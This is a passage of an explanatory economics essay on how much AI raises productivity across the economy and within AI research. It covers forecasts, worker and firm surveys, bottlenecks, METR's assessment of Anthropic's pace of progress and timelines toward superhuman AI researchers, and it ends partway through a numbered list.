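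| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Most of the tenfold gap comes from the first two rows, which determine the share of tasks AI affects. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI would affect about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%. Their estimates of how much AI saves on each task are much closer. With Aghion and Bunel's 40% saving, Acemoglu's forecast would have risen only to about 1%. Data on where people use AI could therefore do much more to settle this disagreement than better trials of AI on individual tasks.

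Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply a similar formula to three scenarios, and the MIT Stone Center presents them alongside the older forecasts. Over six years, total factor productivity rises by 0.7% in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one, in which AI can affect half of all tasks and people use it for 60% of those. The annual gains range from 0.12 to 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for the Anthropic estimate when converted to the same measure.

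### Where people use AI

Surveys can measure how much of their work people already do with AI. In four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed US workers the ten most important O*NET tasks in their occupation, and asked which they did regularly and which of those they did with AI. AI use was highest among managers and professionals, especially in business, finance and computing, and for tasks such as data analysis and writing. It was lowest in personal services and for tasks that require manual work or dealing with people directly.

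Forecasters often start from exposure scores, which predict which tasks AI could affect. Depending on the score, these explain 5% to 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations. Workers with a lot of autonomy use AI more than the scores predict, and clerical workers use it less, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. So even if a large share of tasks is exposed, like the 60% in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, people may not soon use AI for most of those tasks.

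Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of businesses in the US Census Bureau's survey used AI to produce goods and services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. Yotzov and colleagues repeated their executive survey in summer 2026, with nearly 9,000 respondents in seven countries, and found that 78% of firms used AI. But 2% of the firms accounted for more than half of all spending on it. A firm counted as using AI may have rebuilt its operations around it or may have only one marketing employee who uses a chatbot.

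### What firms and official statistics record

According to Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, the executives in the summer survey estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The previous winter, Yotzov and colleagues found an expected gain of 1.4% over three years, or just under 0.5 points a year. Executives presumably know their own firms' sales and staffing well, but few can know what sales would have been without AI.

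These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the time saved by AI becomes output. If a third of workers use AI and each saves 8% of the working week, about what users told the European Central Bank, the saving is 2.7% of all working hours. A gain of 0.2 percentage points a year adds up to 0.6% over three years, so less than a quarter of the saved time would have become output.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) goes beyond people's own estimates by linking a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official monthly data on pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where AI should have an early effect, including software developers, legal professionals and teachers. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, earnings and hours had changed by the same amount for chatbot users as for comparable workers who did not use chatbots. The estimates rule out average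 effects above 2%, and even daily users showed no clear effect.

However, records of pay and hours do not measure output. If a lawyer drafted twice as many contracts in the same week for the same salary, these records would not change, and Humlum and Vestergaard's data on firms' finances end in 2022. Their study is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed workers' earnings by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about productivity.

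More recent Danish data do show lower employment at some firms that adopted AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that did not. By late 2025, employment at the adopters was about 11% below its earlier trend, relative to the other firms. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. If these firms still produced as much as their old trend implied, output per worker would have risen by more than a tenth. But Bonin and colleagues measured employment, not output, and they do not claim that AI caused the gap. Firms that expected to shrink might have adopted AI to cope with having fewer staff.

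The two Danish studies partly disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but they looked only at exposed occupations. Their data also stop a year earlier, when the gap that Bonin and colleagues measured was about half as large.

US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues judge that the rise mostly predates generative AI. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CIO Dive's report on the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Orrell also cites a comparison by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, showing that revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest US technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.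 Several of the seven sell AI or the equipment for it, so their growth is weak evidence of the benefits of using it.

Some studies find larger gains. Babina and colleagues followed firms that increased the share of AI specialists in their workforce from 2018 to 2024. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) reports that a one-standard-deviation faster increase was associated with about one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, and hiring specialists to build AI systems is quite different from buying chatbot subscriptions. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for a federation of chambers of commerce, found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity from 2021 to 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation,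 so it too may be weak evidence about chatbots.

### Why so little of the gain comes through

The most direct evidence is for bottlenecks, at least in software, where Chen and Stratton found that code review held back most of the gain. Tamkin and McCrory found signs of the same problem in other work. Teachers used Claude to plan lessons but not to enforce classroom rules, and a home inspector who writes reports faster still has to travel to the house.

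The order of the steps can matter as much as their number. Shahidi and colleagues, whose work MIT Sloan describes, model a job as a sequence of interdependent steps. Suppose a report takes five steps of an hour each and AI can do three of them instantly, but a person needs half an hour to check each unbroken stretch of AI work. If the three AI steps are consecutive, the report takes 2.5 hours. If a human step falls between each AI step and the next, it takes 3.5 hours, because the person has to make three checks. AI could therefore save 50% of the time in one occupation and 30% in another, even if it can do the same share of the tasks in both.

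Limited use of AI is the simplest explanation for the gap and must account for a good part of it. Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms use AI little or not at all, and the executives in the summer survey used it for an average of only 2.1 hours a week. But AI use at work is already common in the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and provided training, 93% of workers had used one and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Employment and total wages at these workplaces still did not change, so wider use alone may not close the gap.

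A third possibility is that firms have not yet reorganised. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use. That work takes time now and may raise productivity only later. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips or stagnates while firms invest in training and new procedures, then rises once those are in place. Babina and colleagues' results fit this account, since 58% of the AI jobs they studied involved building up a firm's own systems and know-how, compared with 31% of other jobs. But at the start, a J-curve looks the same as a lasting failure to raise productivity. The executives' forecast of 0.6 points a year is a useful test, because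 if reorganisation is the explanation, gains should grow even at firms whose use of AI stays the same.

Finally, the statistics may miss real gains. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the annual accounts that most such studies use, the range of uncertainty ran from about −8% to +5%, too wide to detect the effect they had found in monthly records. Surveys that define productivity as sales per employee can also miss gains when prices fall. If every law firm drafts contracts twice as fast and competition halves the price, clients get twice as much for their money but sales per lawyer don't change.

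Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that nearly 750 US executives perceived larger gains than their firms' revenue and employment implied, and think the extra revenue will probably come later. The executives may also have overestimated the gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they thought AI had saved them time. Mismeasurement could easily hide a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year, but is much less likely to hide one as large as the 1.8% in the Anthropic estimate, which would double the growth rate.

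A firm can find out fairly easily which explanation applies to it by recording how long work waits at each stage. If drafts pile up waiting for review, the firm has a bottleneck, and giving more people AI for drafting would only lengthen the queue. If nothing piles up and few people use the tools, the explanation is shallow use. If nothing piles up and many people use the tools but output is still flat, workers are probably spending the saved time on new tasks, better quality or rest, or they saved less time than people thought.

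### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) attribute weak pass-through to how firms combine people's abilities. In their model, every worker, human or AI, has a level of competence at each task and a level of coordination, meaning how well the worker functions in a larger group.

In their main example, firms need both coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is

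L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a is its workers' average skill at coding and b their average skill at writing. This average corresponds to σ = 0.5, so the weaker skill holds the firm back. A firm of coders has a competence of 1.8. A coder ten times as good would raise that only to 1.98, because the writing would be as bad as before. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5, which none of its members could reach alone.

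An AI can therefore outperform the average person and still perform worse than a team. In the example, people working alone have an average competence of 1.69. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would look far better in a test against individuals, but it would still be well behind the mixed firm.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. As a firm adds workers, output per worker first rises, because people can specialise, and then falls, because they spend more and more time keeping one another informed. With the numbers that Imas and colleagues choose, the best size is

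m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average level of coordination. At 0.75, the level of the coders and writers, the best size is six people. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.97 about 57. Above 1 there is no best size, and output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes.

This gives the model two thresholds. AI crosses the competence threshold when it is better than every human at both tasks. Production then becomes cheaper, but an AI firm still works best with about seven copies of the AI, and people with a talent for coordination become more valuable because they help the copies work together. AI crosses the coordination threshold when c rises above 1. One AI firm then takes over in a large market, and its cost per unit falls towards zero as it grows. Firms with human workers can still survive in small markets. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI has made rapid progress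 towards the first threshold but is still poor at coordination, which would explain why so little has changed in the economy.

The model also implies that change can be sudden. In one version, AI's skill at both tasks stays at 4 while its coordination gradually improves. All 12 coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, still well below the threshold. At that point AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and all 12 jobs disappear at once. If real economies behave like this, today's flat statistics are a poor guide to the effects of slightly better AI.

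There is reasonable evidence that AI coordinates badly, though some of it is old. In tests from 2025, teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over. Adding agents also made some kinds of planning worse. In September 2026, after OpenAI had run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, its researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gave most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for longer.

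Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and that whether AI will cross the coordination threshold is an empirical question. No one has measured c for a real firm. Researchers could give the same large project to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and compare output per agent. The largest teams would matter most because, in the model, output per agent rises at first even when c is below 1. Researchers who tested only a few agents could therefore mistake the ordinary benefits of specialisation for a crossing of the threshold.

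## How much AI speeds up AI research

The companies that build AI should be among the firms most likely to produce more when AI speeds up tasks. Their researchers write and debug code, run experiments, read papers, sit in meetings and decide what to try next. This job suits AI because code takes up a large part of the week, tests can check much of that code, and a small experiment can show within hours whether a change to a model helped. Researchers also use new models before the public does, and they can tell the colleagues who train a model when it keeps making the same mistake.

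AI companies can also spend far more on AI than other employers. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites an OpenAI chart in which researchers at the 90th percentile were using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August. That would come to about $1.9 million each over a working year. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, as dprkay guesses it may be, few law firms would pay it for every lawyer.

### Eight times as much code

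In July 2026, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer how much AI raises researchers' productivity from the growth in Anthropic engineers' code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

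Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, the uplift is

U = M^β

where M is the factor by which code output rises and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time, U = 8^0.5 = 2.83. This is METR's square-root rule again, with eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else.

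Kwa shows that the answer does not depend heavily on σ here, as it did for the economy as a whole. The constant-elasticity formula implies M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), where g is the factor by which coding itself becomes faster. Kwa fixes M at 8 and solves for the rest.

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
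| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When σ is low, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding enormously faster, which frees most of their old coding time for other work. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the eightfold rise. A high σ makes a given speed-up worth more, but it also implies a smaller speed-up, and the two effects nearly cancel.

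Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the change in the estimate is

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β) [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4, and only 0.08 at M = 8, so the estimate's stability across values of σ is partly luck. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5x at σ = 0.5 and 8.5x at σ = 2. Even at M = 8, the estimate is stable only if we observe how much code people produce. Someone who knew only that coding had become eight times faster would estimate an uplift of 2.2x at σ = 0.5 and 4.5x at σ = 2.

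The eightfold rise also sets a lower limit on σ. If coding and other work had to grow in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, no matter how fast coding became. At σ = 0.3, researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on code, which Kwa finds implausibly low. If they still spend more than 17% of their time on code, σ is at least 0.5.

### What could lower the estimate

The share of time spent coding before AI affects the uplift much more than σ does. Kwa uses half because that is roughly the median answer people gave. The uplift would be 8^(1/3), or 2x, if coding took a third of the time, and 8^(2/3), or 4x, if it took two-thirds.

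It also matters whose code Anthropic counted. Kwa reads the figure as an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous year, while Anthropic describes a typical engineer. A few people running many agents could raise the average eightfold while most of their colleagues gained much less. Some contributors also work on products, and their extra code does not make the next model better.

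AI probably speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, where a mistake would have serious consequences. Kwa models this by giving high-stakes code a third of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and treating the two kinds of code as poor substitutes. The uplift then falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x, depending on how much of the old coding time was spent on routine code.

AI may use more lines than people do for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers had completed work both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x in the version with two kinds of code. Kwa doubts that the correction is much larger than this. Code per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025,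 when AI was writing most of it, so the later rise to 8 times can't come mainly from a switch to wordier AI-written code. A company could measure the effect by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of AI-written and human-written code and comparing how much remains.

Some of the code is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If half of the code were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, eight times as much code would have only 4.4 times the value, and the uplift would be 2.1x. Accounting for wordiness as well would lower the uplift to about 1.5x.

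The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, but they may spend too much time on code because writing it has become fun. Suppose that σ is 1, so the best plan is still to spend half the time on code. If researchers now spend 70% on it instead, they do 40% less of everything else, and the uplift is √(8 × 0.6), or 2.2x.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. That gives an uplift of 1.6x under the simple formula.

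If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. Two modest corrections take the figure below 2x, so a range of roughly 1.5x to 3x seems more reasonable than any single number.

### From one researcher to the pace of progress

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was still "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa thinks this is consistent with an uplift above 2x, because a researcher's uplift differs from the research speed-up, which also depends on computing power.

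The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rough rule for combining the two:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Holding compute fixed isolates AI's contribution. The pace of research then scales with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83x multiplies the pace by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x, which Kwa says basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

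In reality, compute also grows. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by the same rule multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, annually. Progress did not speed up at that rate in the past because new ideas also became harder to find. A speed-up is therefore evidence that AI helped only if compute, hiring and other inputs did not start growing faster at the same time.

Cotra also accounts for training compute. Models improve both because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that algorithms account for between two-thirds and half of normal progress. The table applies Greenblatt's weights to algorithmic progress, then adds growth in training compute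 at its old rate.

| Researcher uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace if algorithms are half of progress | Overall pace if they are two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 2.83x | 1.8x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 2.4x | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.3x | 2.7x |

On this calculation, Kwa's uplift would make models improve about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The 1.77 figure applies only to the discovery of better algorithms, so anyone quoting a "research speed-up" should say whether they mean faster algorithmic discovery or faster model improvement.

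Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that algorithms would be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, that would require an uplift of 4x to 9x for researchers. Several months of faster progress would also have used up the easier ideas, so Cotra suggests the uplift needed today may be about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x.

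Those reports are weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Kwa's estimate is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, after better models arrived, but an increase from about 2.5x to 10x in a few months would still be extraordinary. More likely, at least one estimate is wrong or AI now helps with much more than code.

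### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids the chain by measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

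METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

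METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, which is consistent with 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). According to the table above, that speed-up would require a researcher uplift of roughly 4x to 5x. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

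Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

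The redactions largely hide METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, but readers can still see the benchmark trend and argue about its slope. The 80% figure therefore deserves less confidence than the doubling. METR does say publicly that AI working without human help can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

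Anthropic's own statements were close to METR's estimate. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2, but the difference matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's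 early warning threshold.

### How critics read the public data

The benchmark trend rests on a small number of models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the results from public models alone could reflect a one-time jump when Anthropic built Mythos, its largest model family, rather than a lasting change in pace. METR's graph also includes internal models, which Mowshowitz thinks rule out a one-time jump.

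They do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in pace. When dprkay redrew METR's graph that way, the new slope was 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. dprkay thinks progress is now about twice as fast, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report also mentioned hiring as a cause, and one called it the biggest. Benchmarks may also distort the trend, because their designers respond to new models and developers train for existing tests.

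A more serious objection is that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning, not coding agents. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025, so it may have had the same one-off benefit later. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, as their earlier progress was already faster. METR's own explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

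METR partly anticipated this objection by separating the late-2025 acceleration from the current one, but most of its evidence for the separation is redacted. Later data should help distinguish METR's explanation from nostalgebraist's. OpenAI's trend was roughly straight after its own acceleration. If Anthropic's progress also settles at its new pace, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes more likely. METR's becomes more likely if the pace keeps rising without faster growth in compute or staff.

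Data from OpenAI raise another doubt. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that researchers there now use about ten times as much AI as in July, and that code per contributor has risen roughly eightfold, but that the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too.

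Research may have sped up even if the number of experiments stayed flat. Compute limits how many experiments a company can run, and AI may help researchers choose better ones or make fewer errors in setting them up. Still, the pattern resembles the weak pass-through that Chen and Stratton found in ordinary software firms, which is a good reason not to treat an eightfold rise in code as an eightfold rise in research.

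### What this says about other occupations

The work of lawyers, managers and nurses shares some features with AI research, but few of the ones that make AI so useful in that field. The table is a rough guide, since jobs within each occupation vary a good deal.

| Feature of AI research | Lawyers | Managers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most work happens on a computer | Largely | Partly | No |
| A computer can check much of the result | Citations and cross-references | Budgets and schedules | Doses and records |
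| A failed attempt is cheap | In drafts, not in court | Seldom | Seldom |
| More output is nearly always useful | Only if clients need it | Seldom | For care, not for paperwork |
| Workers help build the AI they use | No | No | No |
| Deciding what to do takes judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Something outside the worker's control limits the pace | Courts and clients | Other people's decisions | Patients' recovery and physical care |

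The last two rows show what research has most in common with the other occupations, and AI seems to have helped least there. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration came mainly from carrying out engineering work, not from research judgement. Naam's comparison of real research tasks with benchmarks also suggests that AI struggles with the messier parts of research. A doubling of progress at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that AI can double the output of a law firm or a hospital ward.

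Even the same speed-up would have a smaller effect outside AI research. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and nurses spent a quarter of theirs keeping records, and AI makes both tasks eight times faster. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1 for the researchers, their uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x. A hospital doesn't need eight times as many notes, so σ for the nurses is close to zero, and their uplift is 1/(0.25/8 + 0.75), or 1.28x.

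Kwa's method may transfer to other occupations better than the result does. A law firm could apply it by measuring the share of time lawyers spent drafting before AI, the share they spend now, and the change in the number of contracts of equal quality they finish. Suppose drafting has fallen from 40% of lawyers' time to 25%, and each lawyer finishes three times as many contracts. Drafting is then 3 × 0.40/0.25 = 4.8 times faster. The change in time shares implies that σ is about 0.56, and the constant-elasticity formula gives an uplift of about 1.66x. As with the researchers' code, this holds only if the extra contracts are worth having and lawyers divide their time well.

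Faster AI research could also affect other occupations indirectly, by producing better models. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated AI research to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. For that to happen, faster research must produce models that are better at the work of lawyers and nurses, for example, including the parts that no computer can grade. The forecast could hold even if those workers gain little from today's models.

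## What the pattern implies for the pace toward superintelligence

AI helps AI researchers more than it helps most other workers, and nobody knows how much of the ability it gains on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that require judgement. This could mean that superintelligence is a long way off, since it would have to beat the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Forecasters who expect it soon think AI has to master only AI research first. They expect this to speed up research and produce models that speed it up further, until a later generation learns law, management and other occupations.

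If AI can speed up AI research, the gain a law firm gets from AI today is poor evidence of how long its partners will stay ahead of AI. But this argument works only if AI can take over research without broad judgement, a shortage of computing power doesn't hold that research back, and faster research produces general ability as well as better coding and mathematics.

### Two milestones

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. A company with such an AI would rather have no human researchers than employ the best in the world without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

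The gap between forecasts for an AI that can replace AI researchers and for one that beats all experts implies a forecast about transfer. Suppose someone gives the first a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and the second a 50% chance. If the second can't arrive without the first, that person thinks that if the first arrives before 2028, there is a two-in-three chance that AI will also surpass lawyers, managers and other experts by then, which would leave only months for the step.

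The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the later milestone more exactly, as an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Three months allows for some direct training on each job, so an AI might qualify even if little of its ability had transferred from code to law. The definition excludes in-person jobs such as nursing and car repair. Superintelligence is further off still, and the project defines it as exceeding the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

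The project calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". Its forecast for the AI researcher relies on more calculation, as the table shows.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much uplift each point on Epoch AI's index adds | July or December 2027 |
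| Trend in how far AI automates Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in researchers' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest influence on their forecast, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

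The forecasts have also moved a great deal. In December 2025, the project's model predicted superhuman coding, an easier milestone, for around 2032. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, the timelines had moved to 2027.

The AI 2027 scenario predicted too much progress for a year, and may since have predicted too little. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. METR's estimate now puts the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario.

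### Research without broad judgement

Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. It is the part of AI research that most resembles a lawyer's judgement, and AI is not yet good at it. Fable 5 did little better than guessing when choosing between research proposals.

Taste in AI research may still be easier to train than judgement in law. A lawsuit can take years, but an experiment on a small model can show within days whether an idea was any good, so developers could reward a model for picking experiments that worked. But small experiments can mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the scale of the largest models. An AI that learned its taste from small experiments might therefore miss some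 of the most valuable ideas.

A company can also make up for an AI's poor judgement about which experiments to run by running more of them. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's experiments is useful, compared with one in 20 of the AI's. The AI then needs four times as many experiments for the same number of useful results. Writing the code for them costs little, but running them takes four times the computing power, so the argument depends more on compute when the AI's judgement is worse.

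AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, which they think is likely to produce "growth spurts". If two steps of training each use half the computing power, eliminating one step's use only doubles overall efficiency, and further gains must come from the other step. Some improvements also have a limit, since code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. During such a spurt, progress might look much as it did to METR at Anthropic.

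### Compute and experiments

Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up research. With compute held fixed, a thousand times as much research labour would make research about 45 times as fast. The rule implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and compute. If σ is lower, fixed compute would limit the speed-up, and that limit could be tight.

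Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With compute fixed and labour unlimited, the largest possible speed-up is

(1 − β)^(σ/(σ−1))

where β is labour's initial weight. If labour and compute start with equal weight, this comes to 0.5^(−0.7/0.3), or about five. (The exponent differs from the one for a worker's tasks because a researcher can move spare hours to other work but can't turn them into chips.)

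Research at five times the old pace would still be extraordinary, but that pace would not last, because ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Barnett calculate that with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a feedback loop that runs on software alone would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. They know of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Companies could estimate it by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

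Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Cunningham and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether progress would keep accelerating if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year, so tripling efficiency takes about three times the effort.
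2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch AI's capability index.
3. For AI to supply the next tripling of effort, those seven points have to make research three times as productive. That requires a gain of about 15% per point.

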